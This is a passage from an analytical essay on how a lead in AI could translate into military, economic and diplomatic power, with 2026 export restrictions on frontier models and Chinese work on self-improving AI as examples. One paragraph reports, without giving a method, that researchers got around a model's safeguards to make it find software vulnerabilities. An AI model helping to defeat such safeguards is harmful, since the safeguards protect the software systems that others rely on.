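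The leader can also be wrong, for example if its AI reports that it has located every submarine but has missed one. Fearon doubts that a government would calmly plan a nuclear first strike, because the risks are so large and the gains usually so small. He thinks it more likely that a crisis would escalate, with each side afraid that the other was about to strike first. Better first-strike weapons would add to that fear even if they did not work well enough to disarm the other side.

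Countermeasures can reduce the fear, but some create new dangers. Fearon mentions missiles that receive their targets before launch and need no contact afterwards. This design would stop hackers from redirecting a missile in flight, but it would also stop a government from recalling one it had launched by mistake.

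## Being outgrown economically

A leader might not need to defeat a rival's weapons if its own economy could grow until the rival's was tiny by comparison. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, published in August 2025, Davidson argues that the country ahead in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of world output. It would do this without attacking anyone or breaking international rules, so other states would have no obvious moment to object. Davidson sets aside whether they would go to war to prevent it.

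### How growth changes shares

Economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep their shares of the total. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grew at 3% a year, it would still be eight times as large in a century. Advanced AI could change this because output could buy more labour. Today a country can use its output to build more factories, but not to produce more workers. Once AI and robots do the work, higher output pays for more of both, which raises output again. A larger economy can also afford to develop better technology, and together these effects could make the growth rate keep rising.

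Davidson illustrates such growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start and k sets the pace. It is the same curve as r = 2 in the earlier model of AI efficiency. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY0), which comes sooner for a bigger economy.

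Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, have the same k, and don't trade with or copy each other. If the larger grows at 3% a year at first, the smaller grows at 2%. The larger economy's output would become infinite after 33 years and the smaller's after 50.

| Share of the leader's time to blow-up | Years | Leader's output (annual growth) | Lagging state's output (annual growth) | Leader's share |
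|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 (3%) | 40 (2%) | 60% |
| 1/2 | 17 | 120 (6%) | 60 (3%) | 67% |
| 9/10 | 30 | 600 (30%) | 100 (5%) | 86% |
| 99/100 | 33 | 6,000 (300%) | 118 (6%) | 98% |

The lagging state almost triples its output, but its share of the total falls from 40% to 2%. In the first 17 years the leader's share rises by only seven percentage points, which would look like ordinary economic success.

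The argument holds even if output never becomes infinite. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives the example, in a footnote, of a leader whose economy is 50% bigger than its rival's. At today's 3% growth, that puts it 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same path until output doubles every two years, the leader is still 14 years ahead, but that is now seven doublings, so its economy is 128 times as large. The argument does require growth to accelerate, because if both countries jumped to a higher growth rate at the same moment and stayed there, their shares would never change.

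### Why the leader needs more than half

Countries that trade help one another grow, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else traded freely, and all had the same AI, Davidson's equation implies that the US economy would grow by only 43% in the time the rest of the world grew tenfold. The US share of world output would then be under 5%.

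To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. The leader in AI might reach that share early in the transition. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US nearly three quarters of the total. China, which now produces about a fifth, would reach two thirds. But Britain started small and never came close to producing half of the world's output, so its example is better evidence that a country's share can rise quickly than that it can exceed half.

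The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks such a coalition is more likely than any single country to outgrow the rest of the world, leaving authoritarian states behind. A bloc with more than half of world output also has more bargaining power, because it can refuse to trade and still pull ahead, whereas a country with a quarter would mainly hurt itself by refusing.

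But no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, the United States would have to repeat decades of engineering. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share. It would return to its earlier output in 19 months if output doubled every year, or in seven weeks if it doubled every month.

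The losses might not be equal, though. If the output of a leader with 60% of the world total fell to a sixth of its former level while other countries' output fell to a third, the leader's share would drop to 43%. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible, since the leader could replace foreign suppliers without its output falling.

Those suppliers might also demand a large part of the gains. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argues that a company with superintelligence could get around ASML by stealing its data, hiring its staff, buying it or outbidding it for parts. Davidson replies that the most valuable data are on offline machines and in people's heads, and that replacing ASML would take many months. Meanwhile, ASML could wait and do business with whoever was second in AI. It would lose that option if the leader could sabotage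 every competitor for years, which Davidson calls Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

Members of a winning bloc might also fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc at all. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc united by an ideology, because its members might not expect a smaller group to find an equally strong reason to break away. The fear would matter even less to a single country, whose government could prevent half of its economy from seceding. One commenter is less confident of this, since AI could concentrate so much wealth in a few hands that the government could no longer hold the country together.

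None of these objections worries Davidson as much as the copying of technology, which the leader would also have to prevent.

### Unclaimed resources

If technology reaches its limits, a lagging state that keeps improving can catch up, as in the earlier model of a ceiling on AI progress. A leader could still stay ahead economically by taking resources that nobody owns, chiefly in space, before the lagging state catches up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would be far richer than any rival confined to this planet, even if the rival's technology were just as good.

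Suppose the leader produces 90% of world output when industry in space becomes practical. If each country takes resources in space in proportion to its output, the leader gets 90% of them and keeps that share permanently, even after the others catch up technologically. A country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources only if being first let it shut out the others, and Davidson doesn't know whether being first would do that. Other states would have strong reason to resist while they still could, unless the leader credibly promised to respect their sovereignty.

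Nobody has the technology to do any of this yet. For a lagging state, the argument is mainly a reason not to count on catching up once the leader's progress slows.

### From better AI to more factories

AI can improve in a data centre, but most of an economy's growth requires machines, buildings and energy. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect AI to begin by directing human workers. They guess that this could double each worker's productivity, triple output on top of that through better-run organisations, and double the number of people doing manual work. In their view, these gains together could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year with today's physical technology.

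Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar rate from government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The US input-output tables for 2017 record what each of 402 industries bought from the others. Binder supposes that robots and computer chips replace the workers in these industries, then calculates how fast the industries could grow if they used all their output to expand. They could double about once a year without any new technology. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months.

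Growth is much slower today than it would be with robots because extra factories would have nobody to staff them, so it makes sense to consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Robots would remove this labor limit cheaply. A robot that cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

The economy could not start at this pace, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder estimates how long the shift to making more machine tools would take. The best single measure is the output of utilities, because every industry needs energy and energy supply is slow to expand.

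| Use of equipment | Energy output doubles | Quadruples | Reaches eight times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intensive as now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Allowing for construction time and higher consumption, Binder puts the first doubling at four to five years even with equipment running around the clock.

These figures support Davidson's claim about speed, but they don't imply that shares would diverge, because doubling once a year is still exponential growth. A state that automated two years before its rival would have four times the production it would have had if both had started together, and this advantage would stay fourfold once the rival automated too. It would keep growing only if the larger economy also improved its technology faster. Binder deliberately leaves technological progress out of the calculation,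 but expects it to transform production within a few doublings.

*The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that worsening mineral deposits would barely slow overall growth. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two or three times as much equipment to produce the same amount, but mining is only about 1% of US output. Oil is the exception, since building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the reserves. An economy run on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. A commenter on the study argues that computer chips might also be a bottleneck, because their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder doubts it but had not examined the chip industry separately.

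A cheap material can still stop production if another state controls it. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, graphite, gallium and germanium. According to Open Circuit's *The AI race is really an electro-industrial race* (2025), American imports of these minerals are worth only hundreds of millions of dollars, but motors, power electronics and weapons depend on them. A calculation based on dollar values would understate their importance, because a robot factory can't produce anything if it can't get magnets for its motors.

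The leader may also have little time to outgrow the rest of the world before others catch up. Suppose it has a quarter of the world's physical capital, and everyone else's stays constant until they get comparable AI. The leader's capital would have to double about 1.6 times to match the rest of the world's combined, which would take 19 months at one doubling a year. With a six-month lead, each doubling would have to take no more than 3.8 months. Davidson finds it hard to know whether capital could double in under three months so soon after an intelligence explosion.

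A single company would have to grow faster still. If it had $1 trillion of capital and the rest of the world had $400 trillion, it would need almost nine doublings to catch up, or about one a month for nine months. Davidson would bet against this. Kokotajlo thinks a company, and perhaps even a country as small as Israel, might manage it given a six-month lead and an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*.

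### Behind in AI, ahead in manufacturing

The country that leads in AI may not be the one that can build robots fastest. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state (China is the obvious candidate) could lose the race to advanced AI but still become the dominant industrial power.

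In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that with unlimited money a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If American AI became able to run general-purpose robots seven months before Chinese AI, and each country started building factories when its own AI could do so, new Chinese factories would open 13 to 16 months after the American breakthrough and new American ones after at least 24. The United States could still produce robots first by converting existing car plants in six to ten months, but only as many as those plants could make.

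The supply of parts also limits how many robots can be built. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's supply of precision gears is enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, compared with 16,000 made in 2025. Chinese manufacturers are expanding aggressively in this market, and they work close to their suppliers and customers. If demand soared at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach five to ten million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, so superintelligent managers might exceed these figures.

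A large industrial base could make up for a late start. Suppose the lagging state has twice the leader's industrial capacity but automates it seven months later, and each state's capacity doubles every year once automated. The leader's capacity grows by half in those seven months, but the lagging state's is still a third larger. Binder expects China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher than America's because its economy relies more on labour, though he could not find reliable Chinese data.

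To hold its place this way, the lagging state needs AI good enough to run its factories, but not necessarily the best AI. It would still lose ground if an intelligence explosion had packed many years' worth of progress into seven months, because the leader's AI might then design factories that doubled much faster. A shortage of compute could also hold the lagging state back. By Binder's central estimate, one AI server can replace more than a hundred workers, so a state with a fifth of the leader's chips might have enough. If human-level work needed 100 times as much computing as that estimate assumes, a server would replace about one worker, and many of the lagging state's factories could stand idle.

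Countries with little industry have no such advantage. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* (2026) models developing countries that automate ten years after the leading economies, whose growth eventually reaches 18% a year. After 25 years, average incomes in the developing countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. Low wages are one reason to expect a delay. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000. The result depends on robots being able to do most physical work. If they can't, poorer countries with many young workers could specialise in the jobs that remain.

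### Why many economists expect slower growth

Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes their disagreement with AI optimists largely to "weak links", tasks that hold back a whole economy the way unautomated tasks hold back AI research.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build weak links into a model of economic growth and fit it to US data. If AI continues historical patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. At that rate, a seven-month lead is worth about 1.5% of output. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The historical data behind these projections are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement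 they call "heroic".

Binder argues that a few human tasks would not hold growth back for long. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If only the United States achieved this, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 87%. In practice, many people could not switch jobs so easily, and other countries would be growing too.

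The two sides disagree more about when full automation will happen than about what it would do. In Jones and Tonetti's faster case, growth explodes once machines can do the last tasks, and Binder describes forecasts of slow growth as predictions that full automation will not occur. Past automation suggests that the last tasks will take a long time to automate, but AI might be able to learn new jobs, which past machines could not. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth and found most unlikely to be decisive. It still judged high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted, partly because governments might restrict automation. Binder expects such restrictions to be unstable, since a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them.

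Weak links could hurt a lagging state even if they kept the leader from outgrowing it. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to one link can be very costly, and gives the example of AI used to hack the financial system. A leader might therefore be able to cripple a rival's economy long before the leader's economy was much larger.

### From a smaller share to less power

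A state can get richer every year while it loses power, as the smaller economy does in the 60–40 example. Once the leader produces 600 and the lagging state 100, the leader can match the lagging state's military spending with 5% of its output, even if the lagging state spends 30%. A large population would no longer make up for this, because automated factories need no workers to make drones and shells, and armed forces need fewer soldiers to use them.

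The lagging state could lose power well before the leader produces nearly everything. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. In the 60–40 example, the leader's economy is twice the size of the lagging state's halfway to the leader's blow-up date, when the lagging state still produces a third of their combined output. But a larger economy does not automatically have better weapons, and the lagging state could put a larger share of its output into military research or copy what the leader invents.

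Nuclear deterrence weakens the link between economic output and power. North Korea, for example, is secure despite its small economy. When Winter-Levy raised this point, Davidson agreed that the essay had overlooked it. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would probably also develop the technology to remove a rival's second-strike capability. A nuclear-armed state could therefore keep its sovereignty after losing most of its share of world output, at least until it lost its second-strike capability.

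Even output that stays within a country's borders may add little to its power. If American companies used AI to run factories in Germany, the production would count as German and the German government could tax it. But the government would benefit only as long as it could make the owners pay those taxes. Kokotajlo compares such factories to the mines, plantations and railways that European colonisers built in Africa and India.

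## Losing access, allies and bargaining power

A leader can gain power over another state without attacking or outgrowing it if that state comes to need the leader's AI. Once the state's firms and agencies have built their work around the leader's models, the leader can win concessions by threatening to delay or withdraw access. Meanwhile, the skills and markets that the lagging state used to offer in return lose value. In 2026 the United States held back or withdrew several frontier models, so we can check how such restrictions affect users abroad.

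### Relying on the leader's AI

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht counts 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer of their own to tax or regulate. Americans who lose out from AI can vote for a government that taxes the developers or slows automation, but people in those countries can't, even if American AI disrupts their jobs just as much.

Renting AI to a country gives the leader more control than selling it chips. A chip that has already arrived keeps working after an export ban, so the ban hurts gradually, as the country's chips age and its rivals buy better ones. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers the same day. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare reliance on foreign technology to flying from another nation's airfields, which the owner can close. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can take back a downloaded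 copy.

Leaving a supplier gets harder over time. Chatham House warns that customers can become locked in without noticing, as their software, data formats and staff training come to fit one company's products. Leaving becomes harder still once nobody remembers how to do the work without AI. If a tax office let AI take over the work of 900 of its 1,000 clerks and did not replace them as they left, suddenly losing access to the AI would leave it with only 100 clerks. As of June 2026, Europe's governments and critical infrastructure did not yet depend deeply on American models, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

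### Who got which model in 2026

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations. Officials worried about security and a shortage of compute, though Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Leicht notes that the first list of users included no foreign firms or governments, although Britain's AISI tested the model in April.

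Allies had to ask Washington for access. In May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that Japan would get the model in about two weeks, but it took three. Katayama then announced that the government and some financial institutions had access, and thanked the American officials for keeping their promise (Financial Services Agency of Japan, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). Although the model belonged to a private company, she had raised access to it with Bessent in front of Japan's prime minister. The European Union got access about two months after the first American users.

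The most drastic case came in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny both to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

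The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added a new safeguard.

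Americans and users abroad both lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, but nationality mattered more for Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners and some of its American ones.

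The practical damage was probably small. Anthropic's older models kept working, and AI Frontiers considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained on sale, comparable to Fable 5. The political reaction was much bigger. The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the first use of a "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) rejects that description and argues that the order was not a deliberate move against allies. AI Frontiers finds it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. That explanation fits the facts better, since the order applied to Americans too. But foreign governments still have to plan for what Washington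 can do, whatever it intended this time.

Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one, a stricter condition than OpenAI had expected. The German broadcaster DW reported the end of the delay in July, and most Americans had again waited as long as everyone else.

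Even Britain, one of America's closest allies, briefly lost early access. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites British and American press reports, the White House asked companies in late September to stop giving new models to Britain's AISI, arguing that American models should first be checked in the United States. Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, and by 12 October the White House had reversed the decision.

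Foreign governments can't easily predict the next restriction. The Trump administration reportedly finished its rules for releasing frontier models in early August, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration declined to publish them.

### Does a two-month delay compound?

A delay in getting new models does not compound on its own, although Leicht argues that the effects of a permanent two-month lag "could quickly compound" as new models become useful for research, corporate espionage and running factories. Suppose a new model comes out every four months, each makes a firm 10% more productive, and foreign firms always get it two months late. American firms are then 10% ahead half of the time, so their average lead is 5%, and it is still 5% after three years.

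The claim is most convincing where firms can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage, because the losses from each delay then compound. If American firms used each two-month delay to win 2% of their foreign competitors' remaining customers, and kept them, the foreign firms would lose about 17% of their customers over the same three years. A firm could also use the delay to file patents or do research that improves its next product.

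Losing access to the newest models matters least for ordinary office work. A company that uses AI to translate contracts or answer customers needs a model that does the job at a good price, and AI Frontiers points out that many buyers choose cheaper Chinese models over frontier American ones for this reason. A firm that gets the newest model two months late may not have finished adapting to the previous one. Even some security work does not need a frontier model, if Anthropic's tests of the disputed vulnerabilities are right.

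Leicht's better examples are those in which AI competes against AI. In hacking or financial trading, no fixed level of ability is good enough, because each side has to match the other. For a bank defending its network, the harm from a delay depends on who is attacking. If criminals get an equally capable open-weight model six months after the American launch, a bank that gets the American model after two months has four months to find and fix flaws in its network. But if the attacker is an American intelligence agency with access from the first day, the bank is exposed for the full two months. Leicht cites media reports that the US National Security Agency may already have used Mythos for offensive hacking.

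A two-month delay would also do more harm if AI progress were faster, because models would improve more in that time. An old model might then be inadequate even for work in which nobody is competing to have the best one.

Leicht accepts that it "remains to be seen" how much of an advantage the newest model will keep over slightly older ones. The advantage may grow, partly because compute is becoming too expensive for the companies that follow the leaders. But in early 2026 open-weight models were still only about four months behind on average, so a country that lost access to American models could still use fairly recent ones.

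### From access to leverage

The threat of withdrawal is only as strong as the gap between the leader's AI and the best substitute, plus the cost of switching. Suppose American AI raises a country's output by 5%, while a Chinese or open-weight model would raise it by 4%. Losing American AI would cost about 1% of output once the country had switched. If American models improved until they added 15%, while the substitute added only 6%, the loss would be about 8%. Automated research could therefore give the leader more leverage even if the leader kept the same export policy.

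A leader can also threaten to delay access instead of cutting it off completely. Its companies would lose fewer sales, and the other government would struggle to prove that the delay was political, since Americans sometimes wait for safety checks too. The 2026 restrictions are good evidence that Washington can withhold models, but much weaker evidence that it does so to extract concessions, because the stated reasons were security and compute. Still, a government that needs a favour every time a new model comes out has a reason to avoid quarrels over trade or defence, even if nobody mentions the connection.

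Access to chips can divide a group of allies in a similar way. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have given western European countries easier access to advanced chips than much of eastern Europe. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it. Under a rule like this, a country with less access may do better by bargaining with Washington alone than by acting together with its neighbours.

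Using this leverage also hurts the leader. American AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and AI Frontiers argues that a lasting ban on foreigners using the newest models would have been close to an order for Anthropic to stop developing them. The companies also want foreign revenue. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, warns that American restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors.

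### What a lagging state can offer in return

These drawbacks deter the leader from cutting off foreign customers only as long as it needs what they provide, and AI could reduce that need. If American models write software as well as engineers in Bangalore or Warsaw, American companies have less reason to hire those engineers, and immigration from those countries matters less to the United States. Fully automated AI research would remove the difficulty with foreign employees at Anthropic, because the company could keep developing models without them.

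Expertise may lose value in the same way. AI Frontiers counts Britain's skill at testing AI as part of what makes allies useful to the leader. The September dispute only partly supports this concern, because the White House was willing to do without British testing but changed its mind within weeks. If AI systems learn to test other AI systems well, the next such request might stay in place longer. Foreign markets also matter less to a leader whose own economy is growing much faster than theirs.

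Physical goods should hold their value longer. Leicht lists Dutch chip-printing machines, South Korean memory, Taiwanese chips and the manufacturing skills of Germany, Italy and Japan. Land and electricity for data centres are useful too, because American developers are short of compute. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to AI Frontiers. If American models run in a foreign country's data centres, withdrawing that country's access to them would mean giving up chips that the developers have already paid for and need.

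Leicht acknowledges that none of these advantages is permanent. Better AI could design a replacement for a machine that only one company now makes, or American robots could take over the manufacturing. The lagging state therefore has the most bargaining power before automated research has gone far, when losing access still seems a modest risk.

### The contest for third countries

A lagging China would not have to fear losing access to American AI in quite this way, because it has its own models and Anthropic already refuses to sell to it. It could still lose influence if other countries came to depend on the leader's AI. Countries that buy Chinese exports, supply China with raw materials or support it diplomatically might become more cautious about doing so if China's rival controlled the AI in their banks and armed forces.

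The United States is already organising some of these countries. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories promise to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that could give adversaries a large military or intelligence advantage, according to *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (Park, 2026). They did not promise to avoid Chinese AI, but a country that wants American chips and models now has a reason to keep Chinese companies out of the data centres that hold them.

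China can compete on price. In *China's AI Strategy* (September 2025), the political economist Di Dongsheng urged Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI to as many countries as possible, at a loss if necessary. Di believes the long-term winner will be whichever country's AI can draw data and revenue from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States. The essay proposes a plan but does not show that it is working. Still, each American restriction makes Chinese AI more attractive, because a government can download an open-weight model and use it without Washington's permission.

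Low prices may not be enough to keep customers if automated research widens the capability gap. Schools and small businesses could continue using a cheap model that is a year behind. Banks and armed forces would find this harder because they have to withstand attacks by the best AI. Their dependence also gives a leader the most influence.

Open release also limits China's leverage, because neither Beijing nor Washington could withdraw the models. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are already moving away from open release. If they keep their best models on their own servers, China could also threaten to cut off its customers, but it would have less to offer governments that turned to Chinese AI to escape that threat from the United States.

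## Racing to catch up

A lagging state's most direct response is to compete. It can copy the leader's AI quickly and cheaply, automate its own AI research early, or concentrate on using AI throughout its economy, with the factories and electricity to support it. China is doing some of each. How well each works depends on how fast AI progresses and how much of the leader's knowledge leaks.

| Strategy | Slow progress | Fast progress with leaks | Fast progress behind closed doors |
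|---|---|---|---|
| Following fast and cheaply | Works well | Works if copying speeds up as much as research | Fails, because there is little to copy |
| Automating research early | Small gains, at some cost in compute | Works best alongside copying | Keeps progress going, but with fewer chips the lag grows |
| Adoption, manufacturing and energy | Works well | Works if good enough AI leaks | Buys time while the leader still lacks factories |

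### Following fast and cheaply

A fast follower lets the leader pay to find out what works, then builds a cheaper version. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, describes three Chinese open-weight models of this kind: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth among 189 models. All three cost several times less to use than comparable closed American models, and in some cases more than ten times less. One reason is that each model uses only a small share of its parameters at each step. K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, and the other two use 3–5% of theirs. This saves compute, which Chinese companies are short of.

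Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that China would very likely benefit from offering models that nearly match American performance at a low price, because both Chinese and foreign customers would adopt them. A follower also loses less by releasing its models openly than the leader would, because the leader's models are better.

A state trying to catch up still needs chips. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that Chinese companies supplied a record 41% of AI chips shipped in 2025. The digest calls this a share of global shipments, but a share of the Chinese market would fit better with China's small share of the world's AI compute. ETO also reports that in May 2026 China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a financing round for DeepSeek, which would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese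 developer of language models.

A follower can be patient if progress is slow. *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'* (Deng, 2026) reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, dismissed concerns about lagging in June and expected new opportunities to emerge beyond products like ChatGPT and Claude Code. Latecomers to consumer technology have often succeeded by taking such opportunities, but this strategy assumes that the follower will have later chances to win. If the leader automates its research and stops selling its best models, a follower that depends on copying has to do its own research with fewer chips.

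### The arithmetic of a late start

Suppose the lagging state fully automates its research seven months after the leader and has a fifth of the leader's compute. If each stage of progress takes it 2.24 times as long as the leader, as in the earlier growth model, it falls further behind every month. The table shows when it reaches the level the leader reached 12 months after automating.

| What the lagging state does | Months after the leader |
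|---|---|
| Relies on its own research | 22 |
| Triples its compute | 10 |
| Makes its research twice as productive | 8 |
| Steals the leader's newest model in month 6 and runs it at once | 7 |
| Steals that model and makes its research twice as productive | less than 1 |

A single perfect theft halfway through only restores the original lag, and doubling research productivity does slightly less. Either would be a remarkable achievement, but the lagging state needs both to nearly catch up. The leader could also make its own research more productive, which would cancel out the lagging state's gain from higher productivity.

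A ceiling on progress would help the lagging state more the sooner the leader hit it. If progress stopped at the level the leader reached after three months, the lagging state would get there about 11 months later, even without theft or any other improvement. If it stopped at the 12-month level, catching up would take 22 months. A lagging state can try to steal models and improve its methods, but it cannot control where the ceiling is.

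### China's work on self-improving AI

Chinese researchers usually call automated AI research recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Since early 2026 they have discussed it openly, including in front of officials. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, predicted at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March that "self-evolution" would be AI's main trend of the coming year, and saw an "actionable path" to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

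In September, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a plan for AI that could build its own successors. Some of them work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, and 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) adds Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the paper's five levels:

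1. AI carries out improvements that people designed.
2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what it should learn next.
4. AI decides how to adapt after people start using it.
5. AI redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. About three-quarters belonged to the first two levels and 5.9% (about 29 papers) to the fifth. The levels describe which decisions a system makes, so a fifth-level system does not necessarily keep improving itself. Nobody has yet shown gains that last over successive generations of models. A system can also reach several levels without its model changing. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robotics paper, places its own system at the first three levels, although the system improves only things outside the model.

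Even Level 5 doesn't have to be full automation as defined earlier, because people can still set the goals, protect the tests, allocate resources and veto releases. According to the paper, progress will probably be fastest in coding, where tests give immediate feedback, and slower in robotics, science and medicine.

The motivation for the paper is partly economic. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the paper considers how self-improvement could offset the rising cost of developing advanced AI. This matters more to China than to the United States, because a state with fewer chips gains more from anything that reduces its need for them.

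Zhipu has gone furthest in public. Its founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would start a research plan called "Touch High" to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Tang considers self-improvement a critical path to AGI but also sees new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) "a very plain idea".

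Tang has also described a working example, reported in Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026). Zhipu moved a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto Chinese chips in two weeks and made it run 3.2 times as fast. An agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work. Tang thinks the more important achievement was a layered set of automatic checks that showed whether each change had worked. Every task the agent completes can then become training material for its successor. Tang says this loop has started but is still far from full self-improvement.

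### Do weaker models help or waste compute?

Zhipu's example shows how early automation can make up for the computing power it uses. If half the company's chips had been serving that model, running it 3.2 times as fast would have freed about a third of the company's chips for other work. But such gains soon run out. Software that is new to a chip often uses it inefficiently, so the first improvements are the largest.

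Open-ended research is a harder case, because agents use compute that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose a lagging state has 100 units of compute for research and gives 20 to a team of agents. It has 80 left, so the agents must make each experiment 25% more useful to break even. A leader with 500 units could run an equally large team with 4% of its compute, and would need experiments to become only about 4% more useful. Weaker agents may also need more attempts at each task.

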